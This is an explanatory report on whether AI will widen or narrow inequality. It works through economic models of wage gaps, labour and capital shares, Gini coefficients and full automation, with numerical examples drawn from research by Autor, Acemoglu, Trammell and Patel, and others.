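# Will AI reduce inequality or increase it? The evidence, and the choices that could decide

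## Four gaps that AI could narrow or widen

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from examples to do work that used to need human judgement, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or reading a medical scan. Economists disagree about whether it will make societies more or less equal. Some expect AI to give ordinary workers abilities that only highly trained people had before, while others expect it to replace workers and enrich its owners. Many on both sides say the result still depends on the laws and taxes people choose and how they design AI.

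The previous wave of computing spread its gains unevenly, at least in the United States. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that pay grew much more unequal over four and a half decades, while the real wages of workers without a college education rose weakly and in some decades fell. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) attributes part of this to computers, which took over much of the clerical and factory work that had supported a middle class and made doctors, lawyers and managers more productive. AI can now do some of what those professionals do, so the past trend is a poor guide to how AI will affect inequality.

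The word "inequality" also covers several gaps, which AI could push in different directions.

The gap between workers is the difference in pay between groups such as graduates and non-graduates, or novices and veterans. Several experiments have found that weaker performers gain more from AI than stronger ones, an effect called skill levelling. But a narrower gap in performance does not guarantee a narrower gap in pay, because employers may keep the gain as profit or pass it to customers through lower prices.

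Another gap is between workers and owners of capital. Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres. When AI takes over a task, the money that used to pay a worker for it can go to whoever owns the AI.

Hopes and fears about inequality between countries centre on who gets access to AI and who collects the profits. Autor hopes that AI will give poorer countries more of the expertise they lack in medicine and engineering. So far, AI use in developing economies seems largely confined to a small professional group, according to *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), which lists the lack of English as an official language among the obstacles. Even in a rich country like Australia, the minister Andrew Charlton warns that if Australians merely rent AI tools from abroad, productivity may rise at home while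 the returns go overseas.

The last gap is between people who are assessed by automated systems and people who aren't. An employer may use software to rank job applicants, but someone who gets the job through a friend avoids that ranking. A welfare agency may use software to choose which claims to investigate, which doesn't affect people who never claim benefits. Fair treatment is at stake, and money may be too.

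### How economists measure the gaps

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which has ranged from 20 to 40 percent in developed countries, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025).

A falling labour share matters for inequality because people own capital much less equally than they own their capacity to work. Autor explains in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* (2026), an interview with the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, that without slavery, no one owns more than one worker. Nothing similar limits how many shares or buildings one person can hold. Branko Milanovic points out in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026) that a higher capital share raises income inequality because shareholders tend to be well off already. But if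 people at every level of income owned capital, a higher capital share would not necessarily increase inequality.

The Gini coefficient summarizes a distribution in one number, from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For income, it is the average difference between all pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the average income. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, which is what people own rather than what they receive in a year. For publicly traded shares it is well over 0.9. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

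### Ten people before and after AI

A hypothetical economy of ten people shows how these measures can move in different directions. Together they earn 100. Five earn wages of 4 each and five earn wages of 8 each. One of the higher-paid workers also owns all the capital and receives another 40 from it. AI then increases output to 150. The lower wage rises to 6, the higher wage falls to 7, and capital income rises to 85.

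| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 150 |
| Lower wage (five people) | 4 | 6 |
| Higher wage (five people) | 8 | 7 |
| Capital income (one person) | 40 | 85 |
| Higher wage divided by lower wage | 2 | 1.17 |
| Labour share | 60% | 43% |
| Richest person's share of all income | 48% | 61% |
| Gini coefficient of wages | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Gini coefficient of total income | 0.46 | 0.53 |

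A researcher with only the payroll records would report a great success, because the wage gap has almost closed and the incomes of the poorest have risen by half. A researcher with the tax records would be equally right to report that the richest person's share of all income has risen from just under half to more than three fifths. The four better-paid workers who own no capital have each lost an eighth of their income.

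The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) writes in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that AI may well narrow productivity differences among workers, so that the junior accountant catches up with the senior one. If pay follows productivity, wage inequality would fall. Income inequality could still rise, because part of production would have moved from labour to capital, whose owners were already richer. Leigh presents this as a possibility, not as something that has already happened.

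*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of a real economy, using survey data on the jobs and assets of British households. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. The highest earners also had the most wealth and held a larger share of it in high-return assets such as company shares. In the model, AI therefore lowers their wages but raises the return on their assets. Wage inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, falls by 1.73 percentage points, while wealth inequality rises by 7.18 points.

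The first of those figures is less reliable than the second because it depends on the assumption that AI only replaces labour in the occupations it affects. When Rockall and colleagues assume that AI also makes some of those workers more productive, high earners lose less, low earners gain less or even lose, and wage inequality may not fall. Wealth inequality rises markedly under both assumptions.

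### Inequality and injustice

A gap can widen without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose that the government of the ten-person economy taxes the owner 8 after AI arrives and gives 2 to each of the four workers who lost out. Those workers now have 9 each, up from 8 before AI. The tax leaves the poorest with 6 each and the owner with 84. Everyone is better off than before AI, yet the Gini coefficient of income has risen from 0.46 to 0.50. Something like this may have happened with the internet. In a July 2026 speech published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements), a central banker said that the internet had raised living standards broadly but had probably also increased inequality, because it helped accountants more than construction workers.

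Whether such a result is acceptable is a moral and political question. People who care mainly about the poorest will welcome it, while those who fear that great fortunes buy political power will object even if they accept all the figures.

Conversely, a wrong can leave the income distribution unchanged. Suppose a faulty hiring program gives a job paying 8 to a person who would have earned 4, and leaves the better-qualified applicant with the job paying 4. The error doubles one person's income and halves the other's, but there are still five wages of 4 and five of 8, so the Gini coefficient stays the same. Economists calculate it from the list of incomes, regardless of who receives each one. Assessing the gap between people whom automated systems judge and people whom they do not therefore requires other evidence, such as error rates, reasons for decisions and chances to appeal.

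### Three positions

Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes the best-known case that AI could spread expertise. Expertise pays well when a job requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could do a guard's job, but not the other way round. Computers made information easy to get but left decisions to an educated elite. AI can help with those decisions, so people with solid basic training could take on some of the work that only doctors, lawyers and software engineers do now. Autor calls this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

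Autor acknowledges a difficulty with the argument, which is that the price of expertise falls as it becomes common. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept that tools that let less expert workers do more expert tasks create losers as well as winners. The four workers whose income fell from 8 to 7 are among the losers.

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think ownership will eventually matter far more than skill. Under full automation, when AI and robots can do every task in production, they argue that almost all income would go to the owners of capital. Without heavy, progressive taxes on capital, the richest owners would keep getting further ahead of everyone else. They don't say when this will happen. A narrower wage gap in the 2020s would not refute them, because their argument is about a world in which wages are a negligible part of income.

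Daron Acemoglu, also an economist at MIT, objects to treating the technology as fixed. In *AI's biggest secret* (2025), an essay in Prospect, he argues that AI companies are choosing to build AI that imitates and replaces people when they could build tools that extend what people can do, and that the public can push them to choose otherwise. He repeated the argument in July 2026 in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*.

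Both positions leave room for choice. Autor's hope will be realized only if people use AI well, and the spiral Trammell and Patel describe will happen only if governments fail to tax capital. The two positions differ on which choice matters most and how long the ability to work will be worth much.

### What would show that the outcome depends on choices

Almost anyone can agree that choices matter, so the claim needs a test. Ideally, researchers would compare incomes in two similar countries or firms that adopted the same tool at about the same time, but under different laws on tax, ownership or labour. The most direct evidence for the claim would be a difference in how the gains were divided. If the gains went to the same groups in both places, that would count against it, at least for the laws compared.

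Suppose everyone in the ten-person economy owned an equal share of the capital, while the AI, the output of 150, both wages and the capital income of 85 stayed the same. The lower-paid would then receive 14.5 each and the better paid 15.5, and the Gini coefficient of income would be 0.02 instead of 0.53. The labour share would be 43 percent in both cases.

In real economies, a rule that changes who gets the income can also change how much income there is, so a fair comparison has to count both effects. In a second version of their model, Rockall and colleagues let firms decide how much AI to adopt, and a tax on capital then reduces both inequality and output.

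Industrial robots offer some evidence from outside the models. MIT's *Worker Meet Machine* reports that employers and governments in Germany and Japan trained workers to do more maintenance and inspection as the robots came in, and that the technology created jobs. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, finds it compelling that countries where labour has more power made different choices about technology and their businesses still compete globally. This supports the claim, but only loosely, because Germany and Japan differ from the United States in many ways besides their use of robots, and a competitive business may still divide its earnings unequally.

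Acemoglu's own argument is partly about which tools companies build. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. The first directs every step, so an airline can hire untrained people and pay them less. The second suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, who can then handle harder faults, although veterans may face more competition from beginners. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, where there are essentially no existing workers to undercut. Because nobody has built these tools, the example cannot show how much pay would differ or whether airlines would buy the tools that are better for mechanics.

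Unequal results alone also don't show that somebody chose them. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, explain how one technology can have opposite effects on two occupations under the same laws. If it takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay tends to rise. If it takes over the hardest parts, more people qualify and pay tends to fall.

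## Economic models of the gap between workers

For decades, the standard economic explanation of pay gaps was that new technology makes educated workers more productive, so their pay rises faster than other workers' unless universities produce enough graduates to meet demand. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Unpacking Skill Bias, Automation, and New Tasks*, models of this kind imply that better technology raises the real wages of all workers. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in wages among Americans without a college education in some decades. The older models also leave out the tasks people do at work, so they can't represent a machine taking over part of a job.

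### Losing tasks and gaining new ones

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, start from tasks instead. Firms assign each task to people or machines, and automation shifts some tasks to machines. The people who did those tasks lose that income, which economists call the displacement effect. But production also becomes cheaper, so output grows and firms need more of the work that people still do. Because of this productivity effect, automation can raise pay as well as lower it. The effect is large only if customers buy much more when prices fall, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research.

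Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on ten tasks. Clerks do five of them and an equal number of technicians do the other five, so both groups earn the same. Machines then take over two of the clerks' tasks. The clerks' share of income falls from 50 to 30 percent, while the technicians keep their 50 percent. Output must now grow by two thirds for clerks to earn what they did before, whereas technicians gain from any growth. If output grows by 20 percent, technicians' pay rises by 20 percent and clerks' pay falls by 28 percent.

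New tasks have the opposite effect. If the economy adds two tasks that only clerks can do, each group does five of the twelve tasks and their pay is equal again. But the displaced clerks might not get the new tasks. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of research by Autor and three colleagues, reports that new work pays a premium because it requires expertise that few people have, so the premium can go to people who never lost a task.

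The example also assumes that workers earn no more than they could elsewhere. Some jobs pay more, and economists call the extra pay a rent. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study automation that takes away workers' rents as well as their tasks. A clerk who loses an unusually well-paid job loses more than the displacement effect alone would suggest.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

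Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. In the task model, occupations that lose similar tasks should fare similarly, but *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) shows that these two did not. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping, the easier part of their job, and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting, weighing and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

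Autor and Thompson explain the difference with two assumptions. The first is that experts can do less expert work but not the reverse, so an air traffic controller could work as a crossing guard, but a crossing guard couldn't direct air traffic. The second is that each job is a bundle of tasks, and anyone who takes the job must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can take the job. On this account, inventory clerks' pay fell because more people could now do their job, while accounting clerks could spend more time on work that few others could do.

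Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official descriptions of each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018. They scored a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary writing and typical of one field. Pay fell relative to other occupations where expert tasks had disappeared and rose where inexpert tasks had disappeared, while employment moved in the opposite direction. Separately from this effect, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

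In this model, automation always raises total output but never benefits everybody. When it removes the expert part of a job, newcomers gain and the people already in the job lose. That narrows the overall wage gap if the job paid well and widens it if the job paid badly. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes AI's effect on an occupation's pay as a balance between productivity, which raises it, and the loss of scarcity, which lowers it.

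The result depends heavily on the bundling assumption. If an employer can split a job, giving the hard part to one specialist and the rest to cheaper staff, people who can't do the hardest task can still do the others. Autor and Thompson also assume that customers buy much more of an occupation's work when it gets cheaper. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen instead because firms needed only so much accounting. Since the figures are averages for an occupation, part of the rise in pay could also have come from the worst-paid clerks leaving.

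### People who compete with AI and people who build it

Matthew Jackson of Stanford and Zafer Kanik of the University of Glasgow add something that most models leave out, which is that people have to make the AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three kinds:

- Substitutable workers, such as routine coders and data analysts, do work that AI can do. They can also help to produce AI, for example by checking its output.
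- Builders, such as software architects, can work either in the AI industry or elsewhere, and AI cannot replace them. Jackson and Kanik call them complementary labour.
- Workers tied to final goods, such as nurses and many managers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

The economy has two industries, each with its own production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

AI output = A × (substitutable labour)^(1 − α) × (builders' labour)^α

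Final goods = A_f × (substitutable labour + AI)^s × (builders' labour)^b × (tied labour)^f

A is the productivity of the AI industry and A_f that of the rest of the economy. The exponents in each formula add up to 1 and measure how important each input is, so α is the builders' share in producing AI. The plus sign in the second formula means AI is a perfect substitute for the first kind of worker, so a firm buys whichever is cheaper.

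When A is low, AI costs more than the workers it would replace and nobody uses it. Once A passes a first threshold, firms use both. Substitutable workers and builders start to move into the AI industry, and this continues until A reaches a second threshold, where no substitutable workers remain in final goods. With N for the number of substitutable workers per builder, the thresholds are:

First threshold = (1/Φ) × (N × b/s)^α

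Second threshold = (1/Φ) × (N × (αs + b) / ((1 − α)s))^α

Φ is the constant α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α). If builders and substitutable workers matter equally in producing AI, α and Φ are both 0.5. If there are also four substitutable workers per builder and b is half of s, the transition begins when A reaches 2.83 and ends when it reaches 5.66.

The gap in pay during the transition follows from two prices. Firms are using both AI and substitutable workers, so a unit of each must cost the same. If AI were cheaper, nobody would hire the workers, and if it were dearer, nobody would buy it. Competition among AI producers also forces the price of AI down to what it costs to make, which depends on the wages of the people who make it. Writing w_S for the substitutable wage and w_B for the builders' wage:

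w_S = price of AI = w_S^(1 − α) × w_B^α / (A × Φ)

Dividing both sides by w_S^(1 − α) and rearranging gives (w_B / w_S)^α = A × Φ, and therefore:

w_B / w_S = (A × Φ)^(1/α)

When α is 0.5, the ratio equals (A/2)². A 25 percent improvement in AI productivity, from A = 4 to A = 5, raises the ratio from 4 to 6.25, which widens the gap by 56 percent.

Working out whether anyone becomes poorer requires values for the exponents in final goods as well as the ratio. The table uses 0.4 for substitutable labour, 0.2 for builders and 0.4 for tied workers, and sets output and each group's pay to 100 when firms begin to use AI.

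| AI productivity (A) | 2.83 | 4 | 5 | 5.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 103 | 110 | 115 |
| Pay of substitutable workers | 100 | 78 | 64 | 57 |
| Pay of tied workers | 100 | 103 | 110 | 115 |
| Pay of builders | 100 | 155 | 201 | 230 |
| Builders' wage divided by substitutable wage | 2 | 4 | 6.25 | 8 |

Substitutable workers lose because their wage has to match the price of AI, which falls as AI improves. Tied workers receive a fixed fraction of output, so their pay grows as fast as output. Builders gain because final-goods firms still need them and the AI industry competes to hire them too. As spending on AI grows, a fraction α of it in effect moves from substitutable workers to builders. In this example, that shift raises the builders' share of income from 20 to 40 percent and cuts the substitutable workers' share from 40 to 20 percent.

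After the second threshold, the ratio stays at 8 and everyone's pay grows with output. But with these numbers, AI productivity has to quadruple again, to about 22.6, before substitutable workers earn as much as they did before AI.

Retraining workers as builders does not always narrow the pay gap. Suppose that A is 4 and retraining reduces the number of substitutable workers per builder from four to three. The retrained workers earn more, but the pay ratio is still 4. The larger supply of builders lowers their wage, but it also makes AI cheaper, which lowers the wage of competing workers by the same proportion. Retraining also shifts the thresholds, however. With fewer than two substitutable workers per builder, the economy has already completed the transition at A = 4, so further retraining narrows the gap. At one per builder, the ratio is 2.

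The exact form of the production functions matters little for the ratio. Jackson and Kanik try a more flexible formula for the AI industry and find that the ratio still rises with A and still doesn't depend on how many workers of each kind there are. The assumption of perfect substitution matters much more. If customers preferred a human translator to an equally cheap machine, the translator's wage could stay above the price of AI, and the derivation would fail at its first step. The assumption of competition also matters, because a monopolist would charge more for AI, which would narrow the gap but reduce output.

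The assumption that AI never replaces its builders is also important, and it favours them. Jackson and Kanik do consider AI that helps to produce AI, but even then it takes over only the work of the substitutable workers. In that version the transition never ends and the ratio grows without limit. They also note that if AI production needs other scarce inputs, such as energy or computing infrastructure, part of the gain goes to the owners of those inputs. The more the AI industry spends on data centres relative to salaries, the less its growth has to do with a gap between workers.

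Finally, everyone in the model always has a job. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize much of the theory for comparing the economy before and after a change but ignoring the period in between, when displaced workers may be unemployed or have the wrong skills. A substitutable worker who can't find work in the AI industry would lose more than the 43 percent in the table.

### A gap that may narrow first and widen later

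The models so far have treated workers as members of groups. The gap between stronger and weaker workers in the same job can behave differently, and AI's effect on it may reverse as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) analyses a job in which workers perform the same tasks with different levels of skill, and each hands a task to AI only if the AI does it better.

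In a simple example, a job has two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the worker's skills at the two tasks. The stronger worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks, and the weaker worker has a skill of 1. AI can do only the first task.

| AI's skill at the first task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
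| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Until the AI's skill reaches 4, only the weaker worker uses it, and the difference in output shrinks. After that, both use it, and the stronger worker gains more from each improvement because they are better at the second task. By the time the AI's skill reaches 16, the difference is larger than it was without AI.

The ratio, however, never goes back up. Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output, which rises in the later stage, but the Gini coefficient would be the same in each of the last three rows. The ratio can rise too if skill at one task compensates less for weakness at the other. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 0.5, instead of the 1 that the square-root formula implies, the ratio in this example falls from 4 to 2.5 and then climbs back towards 4.

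The gap narrows at first only if the stronger worker is better at the task that AI takes over. If the stronger worker is worse at that task, that worker adopts AI first and the gap grows from the start. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematical and verbal college entrance test scores of 1,618 Americans, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. If skills generally go together like this, and AI is better than weak workers but not yet better than the best, the gap should narrow. Seven of the ten experiments and natural experiments they list found that it did. The pattern may differ within a single firm, because if a company hires only people who are about equally good overall, those who are better with numbers will tend to be worse with words.

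In this model, workers' skills never change. If someone could learn the second task by watching the AI do the first, they could keep catching up, and the gap might not widen later. The job is also fixed, and everyone does the same one. Lichtinger objects in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that people in most workplaces do different jobs. In a law firm, for example, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients. AI could make all the associates equally good at memos without narrowing the gap between associates and partners, or between lawyers and cleaners.

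Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2025) reach a similar reversal in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* by separating judgment from skill at carrying out an idea. They distinguish two kinds of judgment: noticing that something could be improved, and knowing what to do once the facts are clear. A doctor with an accurate AI diagnosis, for example, still has to choose the treatment.

In this model, a better tool helps people in inverse proportion to their skill. For example, a skilled designer might add 100 to a product's value each time they spot an opportunity, while a designer with half the skill adds 50. A tool that gives the first designer an extra 20 gives the second an extra 40, so the difference between them falls from 50 to 30. But if two designers are equally skilled and one spots twice as many opportunities, they add 100 and 200 without the tool, and 120 and 240 with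 it. The difference grows from 100 to 120, although the one who spots more opportunities still adds exactly twice as much.

How people differ determines which effect dominates. If they differ much more in skill than in the ability to spot opportunities, the spread of pay first falls and then rises as the tool improves. If they all have the same skill, the spread rises from the start. Agrawal and colleagues measure the spread by the variance, which grows when all incomes grow in proportion, and they note that relative inequality can fall while the variance rises. They also assume that pay equals the value a worker produces, but an employer with little competition for staff could keep much of the extra 40.

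The value of human judgment also depends on AI not acquiring it. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models an AI that can answer both routine and new questions. Human geniuses concentrate on the questions furthest from existing knowledge, and if AI becomes nearly as efficient as these geniuses, it may displace routine workers completely. The weaker workers who were catching up in the earlier stage would then no longer be part of the comparison between workers.

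None of these models treats the direction of AI progress as a choice companies make, but in at least one of them that direction affects pay. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models an AI that solves some problems alone and refers others to people. If the AI gets better at what it already does well, people's wages rise. If it gets better at what it does badly, fewer problems require a person, and wages may rise or fall. When computing power is abundant, wages also rise if people and AI get better at combining their abilities on the problems the AI refers. This gives some support to Acemoglu's view that the kind of AI companies choose to build matters for workers.

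## Economic models of the gap between workers and owners

Models of the pay gap between workers mostly leave out the people who own the machines. How much income AI could shift from workers to owners depends on how each group's earnings change as the number of machines grows. Economists summarize this relationship with a single number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

### How easily machines replace people

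The elasticity describes how firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms then use 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, perhaps because somebody still has to run each machine, the elasticity is 0.5.

Suppose owners receive 40 percent of income and workers 60 percent, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. Each machine's earnings fall relative to a worker's wage by a factor of 10^(1/E), where E is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

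When E is 0.5, that factor is 100, so ten times as many machines together earn a tenth as much relative to wages. Owners get 4 for every 60 that workers get, or about 6 percent of the total. When E is 1, the factor is 10, which cancels the increase in machines, so the capital share stays at 40 percent. When E is 2, the factor is 3.2, so owners get 126 for every 60 that workers get, or about 68 percent of the total.

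| | Before | After, E = 0.5 | After, E = 1 | After, E = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 156 | 251 | 348 |
| Capital share | 40% | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| Owners' total income | 40 | 10 | 100 | 236 |
| Total wages | 60 | 146 | 151 | 112 |
| Earnings per machine (before = 100) | 100 | 2 | 25 | 59 |

Workers earn more in every case in the table. When E is 2, their wages nearly double even though their share of income falls by almost half. But the table covers only the effect of having more machines, and wages can fall if a new kind of machine takes over people's tasks.

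### Why Piketty may have been wrong about the past

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until something like a war interrupts it. Rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster. Trammell and Patel accept this part of the argument. Among the largest American university endowments, for example, those that started bigger earned higher returns, probably because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments.

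But concentrated ownership produces much income inequality only if the assets earn a large share of national income. Two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which barely affects the country's income distribution because carrots account for so little of its income. Piketty's conclusion therefore requires capital's share of income to rise as the rich accumulate more capital, which happens only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1.

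Trammell and Patel think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour limits production. If machines could already produce goods without workers, each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

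Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France, which had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the 20th century. If the elasticity were below 1, capital's share of income should have risen when capital was scarce, but it fell. Housing may explain this. The economist Matthew Rognlie (2016) found that, after subtracting depreciation, the long-term rise in capital's share in large developed countries came entirely from housing. In the rest of the economy, the recent rise only reversed an earlier fall.

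Rognlie also argues that depreciation makes Piketty's argument harder to sustain. Suppose that replacing worn-out machines used up 10 of the owners' original 40. With ten times as many machines, replacements would take 100, which is about all the owners earn when E is 1. Their share of income after depreciation would then fall from a third to almost nothing, even though their share before depreciation, shown in the table, stays at 40 percent.

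### What full automation would change

All this evidence comes from economies in which people have to operate the machines. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but a robot could work without a person. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, additional robots would stay useful however many there already were, and capital's share of income would approach 100 percent.

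In a note added in January 2026, they explain that people could still have jobs in such a world, even very well-paid ones. It would arise if capital were abundant and every product had a machine-made version that customers regarded as a close substitute. If some important goods still required people, the labour share could rise instead because of the Baumol effect, in which machine-made goods become cheap and people spend a larger share of their money on the rest.

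If nearly all income came from capital, income would be distributed as capital is. If everyone also held the same mix of assets, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the figure for wealth. But property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Company shares are a better claim on an automated economy. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent and everyone else owns 7 percent, so the Gini coefficient for shares exceeds 0.9.

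Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality would level off at around 0.95 if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided large losses. They expect it to go higher because the rich save more and earn higher returns. If one family's fortune grows by 6 percent a year and another's by 4 percent, the ratio between them doubles about every 36 years. Rising wages and falling returns used to counteract this widening, but under full automation they no longer would.

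Some of the difference in returns comes from unequal access to private companies. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. The proportion of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of assets such as proprietary technology, which small investors can't easily value.

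Trammell has since put less weight on this point. In June 2026 he told Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that buying a share of the whole economy is already fairly easy and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. But a stock market listing doesn't help people who have nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

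### A rising share or the whole of income

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 percent, but a share close to 100 percent is much harder to reach. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2 and capital's share starts at 40 percent, capital per worker would have to grow about 800-fold for the share to reach 95 percent, and 22,000-fold for it to reach 99 percent.

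People will accumulate that much capital only if its returns keep covering both the value that machines lose each year and the reward investors want for waiting instead of spending their money now. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5 percent.

Suppose that the elasticity is 2, machines earn 12 percent a year before depreciation, and the hurdle is 8 percent. Capital per worker then grows about fivefold before the return falls to 8 percent, and the capital share stops at 60 percent. But when the elasticity is above 1, the return has a floor, which in this example is two fifths of its starting level. If machines earned more than 20 percent at the start, the return would never fall to 8 percent and accumulation would continue forever.

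AI could raise the hurdle as well as the return, because rapid progress makes older machines obsolete. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year, which would put the hurdle at 33 percent. Machines in the example would have to initially earn more than 82 percent a year. Returns would also have to stay above the hurdle at every future level of capital, even if land or energy became scarce.

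Recent evidence on this is mixed. Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had since come out. That is evidence against rapid obsolescence, but it covers only one product in a period of soaring demand. Patel also cited the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even as the number of transistors has grown enormously.

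Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself in a year would easily clear Albrecht's hurdle if the price of robots held steady. But Trammell acknowledges that the price could collapse. Even if one robot could become a hundred within a year, its owner might be able to buy only a little more than before.

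Jackson and Kanik's model shows that a worker whom a machine can replace perfectly still earns what the machine would cost, so the labour share would disappear only as machines became extremely cheap or extremely numerous. Albrecht therefore overstates the effect of perfect substitution in describing it as another route to a capital share of 100 percent, in which labour becomes worthless.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Albrecht is asking how easily capital can replace labour in a world where, by assumption, it already has. Albrecht is more concerned with the decades before that happens, when labour would still matter and a tax on capital could lower wages.

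### When automation raises the return on wealth

Albrecht's basic model assumes that savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) drop that assumption in *Uneven Growth*, and automation is worse for workers in their model as a result.

In their model, fortunes don't last. Each year every household has some chance of losing all its wealth and having to start again from its wages, much as heirs squander inheritances and businesses fail. The rest of the households have to save quickly enough to replace what disappears, and they do so only if the return exceeds their impatience. The more important capital is to the economy, the higher that return has to be:

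Return on wealth = impatience + p × s × net capital share

Here p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, s measures how reluctant people are to postpone spending, and the net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. If impatience is 5 percent, p is 4 percent and s is 2, the return rises from 6.6 percent to 7.4 percent when the net capital share rises from 20 percent to 30 percent.

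A higher return for owners leaves less for workers, because any gain in productivity has to go to one group or the other:

Productivity gain = labour share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the cost of using capital

Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent and the cost of using capital by 10 percent, in an economy with a capital share of 34.5 percent. Owners take 3.45 points, more than the entire gain, so wages fall by about 1.5 percent. Moll and colleagues get a similar result when they simulate American automation between 1980 and 2014. Output grows by 11 percent and the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, but the average wage ends up 1 percent lower, whereas it would have risen if the return had stayed fixed.

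A more detailed version of the model also reproduces much of the rise in top incomes. In this version, automation raises inequality among the rich from 0.54 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the richest tenth of the top 1 percent receives 45 percent of the top 1 percent's income instead of 35 percent. This increase in inequality is about three quarters of the one that Piketty and two colleagues estimated from American data. However, Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation in the model to account for the whole fall in the labour share since 1980. If the labour share fell partly for other reasons, automation explains less of the rise in top incomes.

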